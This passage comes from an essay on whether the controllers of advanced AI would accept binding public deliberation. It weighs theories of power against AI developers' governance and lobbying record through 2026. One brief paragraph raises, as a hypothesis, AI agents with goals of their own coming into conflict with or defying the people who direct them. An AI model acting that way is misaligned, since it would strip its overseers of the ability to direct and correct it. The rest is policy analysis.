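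A controller could accept more than either theory predicts out of moral curiosity, a wish to be seen as legitimate, or a fear of revolt strong enough to make an elite share power.

### Rival controllers

Foreign threats led some nineteenth-century rulers to accept industry because it strengthened their armies. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to speed up the adoption of AI, since countries that rely on people for defence or economic development could fall behind those that give more power to AI systems. Deliberation might instead weaken a country's position, if a rival gets ahead in the meantime.

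In the illustration, advisory deliberation was worth 1.01 to a secure controller. If the delay gave a rival a 4 per cent chance of overpowering him, the value of deliberation would fall to 1.01 × 0.96 = 0.97, and he would refuse it even if he did not fear what his own citizens might say.

The size of this risk depends on what has to stop while people deliberate. A citizens' assembly can meet while engineers carry on working, so it need not delay anything. The long reflection would require a much larger pause. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years. A 200-year reflection meant to prepare for changes on that scale would have to hold them off until it finished, so it would have to prevent even modest growth. If one of two equal powers stopped growing for 200 years while the other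 grew at 3 per cent a year, the first would end up with less than a third of 1 per cent of its rival's output.

Wars have also given rulers a reason to share power. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they depended on their citizens for taxes and military service. For example, the need for a motivated army encouraged states to extend political rights. A controller would not need to win over an army of AI systems this way, and so might respond to a foreign threat by building more AI without offering the public anything.

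Rival controllers could remove the problem of delay by agreeing to slow down together. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic that they could, at least if AI reliably does what they want, because few people would have to agree and truthful AI advisers could warn them if competition was leading to disaster. It therefore questions whether leaders such as Trump and Xi would let rivalry strip them of power. In its view, the greater danger is that a few people will end up with power while everyone else loses it.

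An agreement between controllers might give the public time to deliberate, or it might let a few governments and companies divide the future among themselves. Olson's history of 1689 suggests that rivals who cannot defeat one another will share power, but the rivals of 1689 shared it first with each other. The public would more easily gain a place in such a settlement if at least one rival still needed public support.

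### Could markets and democracy keep power contestable?

Goldstein and Salib think writers on the far future have underestimated liberal institutions, meaning markets with democratic governments to correct market failures. If they are right, controllers may never become secure enough to refuse deliberation. They also suggest that liberal societies have been holding something like a long reflection for centuries through elections, argument and trade, so it is unclear what a new process would add.

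They argue in part that early control of a resource does not usually last. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners who hoard a resource encourage other people to invent substitutes, and a democratic government can break up a company that becomes too powerful, as the U.S. government did with Standard Oil. But Standard Oil had no army, and the government did not depend on it for police or defence. The precedent would be much less reassuring if a company's AI systems ran those services.

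Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with rentier states. The comparison relies on the work of the economist Hazem Beblawi, who described countries that live on income from abroad and need few of their own people to collect it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners to pay, and they could threaten to shut down production. If a single company owned all the AI, voters could easily support taking it over and sharing the proceeds, since almost none of them would lose by it.

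This last argument draws on selectorate theory, which explains a leader's policies by how many supporters he needs to stay in power. A dictator who depends on a few generals can buy their loyalty with private favours. A leader who needs half the voters cannot afford favours for them all, so he wins their support with public goods such as roads and education. On this theory, it does not matter much whether voters produce anything, as long as the leader needs their votes.

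However, a government that took over the only AI company would become the controller and own the source of its revenue, as the Gulf oil states do. Goldstein and Salib accept that such states can stop caring what their citizens think, but they point to Norway, where the state holds much of the oil wealth and still responds to voters. *The Intelligence Curse* partly supports them, citing a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it discovered oil.

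The evidence from oil therefore supports Goldstein and Salib where democracy is already strong, but offers little reassurance elsewhere. It also comes from states that could use oil money to pay for an army but still needed human soldiers, police and officials, whom AI might replace.

Goldstein and Salib concede that elites would lose a special incentive to redistribute if the risk of revolution fell to zero. In the theory of democracy they take from Acemoglu and Robinson, the rich avoid a revolution by extending the vote, because a promise to share their wealth would not be believable on its own. Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why the risk might not disappear. New technology could make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens, and AI agents with goals of their own might come into conflict with leaders.

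Cheap weapons might make rulers more afraid of the public, though the Chinese police responded to unrest by buying more surveillance. The second reason does not help much here, since a controller is by definition someone who can direct the AI. If the AI systems could defy him, he might be unable to block a deliberation, but the public could not count on the systems to hold one.

Much therefore depends on who owns AI, and Goldstein and Salib describe four possibilities. A government might own one dominant system, or a handful of companies might compete with similar ones. Ownership could be widespread because cheap models are almost as good as the best, or billions of AI agents might own themselves and sell their labour. The objection applies most strongly to a single government-owned system. It hardly applies if good models are cheap and widespread, because then nobody can stop others from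 using them, so there are no controllers in the sense used here. Growiec and colleagues expect high training costs and winner-takes-most markets to concentrate ownership, though they also discuss ways to give everyone a stake in the capital.

Goldstein and Salib are sceptical that AI would produce an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No such institution has ever existed, and they see no obvious path to one from a liberal democracy. They focus on whether most of the world's powers might agree to create one, and reasonably doubt that those powers would. In MacAskill's scenario of a rapid intelligence explosion, no such agreement is needed, because one project could get far ahead before others had decided how to respond.

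Their strongest point is that a democracy's next election is already scheduled and its result is binding, so the controllers would have to act to stop it. The objection supposes instead that deliberation will happen only if the controllers allow it. To escape the election's result, a government that controlled advanced AI would have to cancel or rig the election, and a company would have to defy the government that won. Both are riskier and more visible than declining to convene an assembly.

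Elections also show that people with power regularly accept a binding procedure that could remove them. Goldstein and Salib give a common explanation, that losers accept the result because they expect a chance to win later. In the illustration, this means ℓ is high. Advanced AI could lower ℓ if the winner of one election could use the systems to make sure of winning every later one. A government that expected its opponents to do that would have much more reason to prevent the election.

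## How have AI developers acted when their own control was in question?

The conduct of today's AI developers is weak evidence of what the controllers of advanced AI would do, because these developers do not yet have that kind of control. Several companies have models of broadly similar ability, and none can shut everyone else out of advanced AI. They need investors, customers, chips and skilled staff, and courts and legislatures can still overrule them. A company that accepts a rule under these conditions might refuse it once it no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

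In the years up to December 2026, AI developers faced disputes over who runs the company, which outside rules apply to it, and what values its AI should follow. None of these disputes involved an organised public discussion with binding results. The nearest substitutes are laws and formal powers to remove a company's leaders. The record can still show whether companies resist more when their control is at stake than when they could lose only money or convenience.

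### OpenAI's board and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later set up a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, to raise money from investors. On 17 November 2023 the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

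The directors could legally remove Sam Altman, but the employees and Microsoft could in practice overrule them, because the company was worth little without its staff. Many employees were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and a collapse would have ended the sale. They may simply have thought the board was wrong, since it never explained its decision to them in detail. Whatever their reasons, the first serious use of a power meant to restrain OpenAI's leaders left those leaders stronger than before.

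The next attempt to restrain them came from outside and did better. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would hold shares in the company but no longer control it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in those states, so OpenAI needed them not to object. It dropped the plan to end the non-profit's control in May 2025 after talks with them, and completed a different restructuring that October. On the final terms:

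- The non-profit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the non-profit can halt the release of a model.
- Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in how OpenAI is governed.

This is the clearest case of a developer accepting a binding limit on its own control. But OpenAI was in a poor position to refuse, because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made part of a large investment conditional on a restructuring. Louis XVI was in a similar position when he needed money from the Estates-General. The limit may also prove weaker in practice, because almost the same people sat on both boards at first, so the non-profit's directors would mostly have been overruling themselves. The attorneys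 general required at least two separate directors, but gave OpenAI a year to find them.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, voluntarily created a restraint on its leaders called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the arrangement just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, although one of those four was empty, and other shareholders elected the remaining three directors. The agreement that governs the trust was not public.

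Anthropic's founders gained voting power when the company went public in November 2026. They hold a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes.

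News reports usually describe the trust as still choosing a majority of the board, but it elects only three directors on its own (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). It also nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. A stock-exchange rule would normally require independent directors on that committee, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using an exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, who is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

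The founders can also abolish the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this would require the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could side together against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more safety tests. Much the same alliance defeated OpenAI's board. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, so a long delay could cost them a great deal.

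The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, but Lichtenberg points out that the special share would preserve their controlling vote even if they gave away 98 per cent of their shares. They are willing to become economic losers, at least on paper, but have taken care not to become political losers, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would predict. The founders also have a public-spirited explanation, which is that outside investors who could outvote them might force the company to release a model early to protect the share price.

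Nobody outside Anthropic knows of a case in which the trust and the founders wanted different things. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that their agreement helped the company delay the release of its Mythos model for several months, but that they felt Anthropic was leading the field at the time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely. Once enough of them have left, he expects the trust to run it, but to focus on good corporate governance and not especially on AI safety.

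### When a government wants to give the orders

Governments are the other likely controllers. In 2026, the United States government and Anthropic disagreed over who decides how Anthropic's models are used. The company had supplied its models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024 through Palantir, a defence contractor. According to NPR, Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Talks broke down in February, and the government designated the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

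Anthropic risked losing government business to keep a say over these uses, which a desire for profit does not easily explain. It may have acted on principle or to defend its authority over its own systems, and an outsider cannot tell which from the refusal alone. The government more clearly wanted to direct the systems, since it punished a company for setting conditions on their use.

Political leaders have also intervened in decisions about who runs a company. Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI. The board said it did not intend to bring him back, but it reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump and Vice President Vance had pressed the directors to reinstate him. As at OpenAI, the board had the formal authority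 to choose the chief executive but could not keep its decision in place.

### Support for and opposition to particular laws

Most proposed AI laws would leave a company's leaders in charge but restrict what they can do, and the companies have disagreed about these laws for years. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to prepare safety plans and to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the bill. The governor vetoed it.

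A milder California law, SB 53, followed in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, while OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they already followed federal or European rules.

OpenAI's position has changed the most. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and proposed that developers cooperate with the federal government voluntarily. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent checks and audits of AI. They also endorsed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

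This conduct counts against the idea that developers block every limit on themselves, but the commitments differ in strength. An evaluator who can inspect a model and report on it, but cannot stop its release, can only advise. The safety committee that the attorneys general obtained at OpenAI has more power. The accord that AI companies reached with the White House in September 2026 is legally weaker than either, because it is voluntary and a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

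Anthropic's statements about slowing down are also in some tension. When its shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as more conditional. On his reading, Anthropic will admit the evaluators even if no other company does, but it will pace development only if the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to build better AI. A company in that position could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to go first.

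### Two political networks funded by AI money

People with large stakes in AI have also tried to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. It favours light national regulation, and its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a related non-profit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

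| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the 2026 midterm elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two results outstanding | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Alex Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in June. His defeat looks like a warning to other legislators, but it is a poor measure of what money can do, because his side spent more.

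The win rates are also a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. As voters turned against data centres and worried about their jobs, both networks largely withdrew from close contests. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending went to competitive races in the general election. Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million in September, according to a New York Times report relayed by Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

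Olson would have expected people with so much at stake to pay for lobbying themselves. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in this election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Not all of this money was about AI, since the donors had other political aims too. But people connected to two leading developers also spent heavily against each other, which Olson's account does not predict, because a coalition defending a common income should avoid doing so.

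### Attempts to override state law

Much of the fight has been about whether the federal government or the states should decide. *Pre-emption* means that a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. It can replace many state rules with one national rule, or remove the state rules and put nothing in their place.

A ten-year moratorium proposed in Congress in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without setting a federal standard in their place. Dario Amodei publicly argued against it. The Senate removed it from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

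The Trump administration then tried to get a similar result without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the steps. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a group solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

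Colorado is the most plausible example of a successful block. Its 2024 AI Act was meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the Act with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado's politicians had doubts of their own and had already postponed the Act in 2025.

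The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut and asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. The association's president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses and may drive some services out of a state. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes him as saying that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator on the same panel, responded to proposals for a three-year ban on state rules by saying that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

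That three-year ban came from Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, who introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would have applied only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. States could not have added requirements for those developers on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting.

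After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, Trahan began rewriting the Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues relay that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and that the new version would add audits and disclosure where AI systems help to build their successors. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors of both parties also want to keep a role for the states. By early December 2026, no federal law yet overrode state AI rules in general.

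### Asking the public what AI should value

Developers have been much more willing to ask people how AI should behave than to let them decide how companies should.

| Exercise | Participants | What changed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023) | Ten teams, each asked to involve at least 500 people | Prototype methods, and a new team at OpenAI to develop them | No |
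| Anthropic, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude | No |
| Meta, community forum on generative AI (2023) | 1,545 people in four countries | Published findings to inform Meta's work | No |
| OpenAI, survey on its rules for model behaviour (2025) | More than 1,000 people in many countries | Some changes to the rules | No |

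OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public, and said at the start that the results would not bind it. Its 2025 survey was more closely tied to a real decision. OpenAI compared people's views with the document that sets out how its models should behave, then adopted some of the changes people preferred and declined or postponed others.

Anthropic's experiment went furthest in turning public views into a working system. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic and its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model to follow it. About half of this public constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written for Claude. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution and showed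 less social bias in tests. Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution for its products, but in 2024 it added a principle on disability rights from this work to Claude's constitution.

Meta had earlier held a forum of about 6,000 people on bullying in virtual reality. In 2026 Anthropic invited the public to submit its hardest questions about AI and promised to show its work as it addressed them. Promising to answer questions gives the public less influence than a vote on a constitution, even an experimental one.

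The companies decided what each exercise would cover, and none asked who should command the systems, own them or get the profits. Under any of the theories, a power-holder has little reason to resist such a discussion. So these exercises show that developers find public advice useful, or good for their reputation, but they hardly test the objection. A better test would be for a company to promise in advance to follow the result on a question it cared about.

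### Resistance by what was at stake

The table below treats a rule as binding if somebody outside the company's leadership could in principle enforce it.

| Case | What was at stake | Advisory or binding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board removes Altman, 2023 | Who runs the company | Binding on paper | Resisted and reversed |
| Attorneys general review OpenAI, 2024–25 | Non-profit control | Binding | Accepted, after OpenAI had proposed to end it |
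| Anthropic's trust, up to 2026 | Choice of directors | Binding, but founders and shareholders can end it | Accepted, then narrowed |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety duties | Binding | OpenAI, Google and Meta resisted; Anthropic gave qualified support |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024–26 | Duties to prevent discrimination | Binding | xAI resisted in court |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Outside checks | Binding if enacted, at least in part | OpenAI and Anthropic accepted |
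| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Access to the company's work | Voluntary | OpenAI and Anthropic accepted |
| White House accord, 2026 | Internal conduct | Voluntary | Accepted |
| Public-input exercises, 2023–26 | Behaviour of models | Advisory | Accepted |

Companies accepted every advisory or voluntary arrangement here and divided over the binding ones. Whenever someone could have taken control from their leaders, they resisted or kept a way to avoid it. The two theories predict this pattern, but nine cases chosen for their prominence cannot establish it. The binding rules were also more expensive to follow, so a company that cared only about cost would have behaved in much the same way.

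### Why a company might ask for rules

Some AI developers ask governments for more regulation, which is odd if they want to keep their power. One explanation is that they are sincerely worried. This fits Anthropic best, since it supported rules that other developers opposed and accepted a damaging dispute with the Pentagon. It may also fit Musk. He backed SB 1047, which was about catastrophes, while his company sued over a Colorado law about discrimination, so he may think that only catastrophic risks need a law.

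Fear of liability would also make companies want rules. A developer that has followed an official standard is in a better position if sued, and SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. A single national standard is attractive for the same reason. This explanation fits OpenAI's move from voluntary cooperation to mandatory rules fairly well, because several states had passed their own laws by 2026 and the company could no longer expect to avoid them.

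Large companies might instead want rules that their competitors would find harder to meet. The details of the bills give this explanation limited support. The FRONTIER Act would exempt small firms below its computing threshold, though it could still slow a rival that was about to cross it. Anthropic insists that everyone slow down together, which would hold back its competitors, but a worried company would also ask for this if stopping alone would do it too much harm. Its decision to admit evaluators without waiting for others is easier to explain by concern, or by a wish for a good reputation.

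Meta and the investors behind Leading the Future have shown less interest in new duties of any kind. In 2025, Meta set up its own political committees to support state candidates friendly to the industry. Meta and these investors may believe that regulation would slow a technology that does far more good than harm, and that belief could be as sincere as Anthropic's.

Even sincere leaders of an AI company might refuse to give up control. Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus, according to The Standard. A founder who believes this has a moral reason to keep power as well as a selfish one, and the moral reason grows stronger the more dangerous he thinks AI is. He might support strict rules for the whole industry and still resist a public vote on whether he should be in charge.
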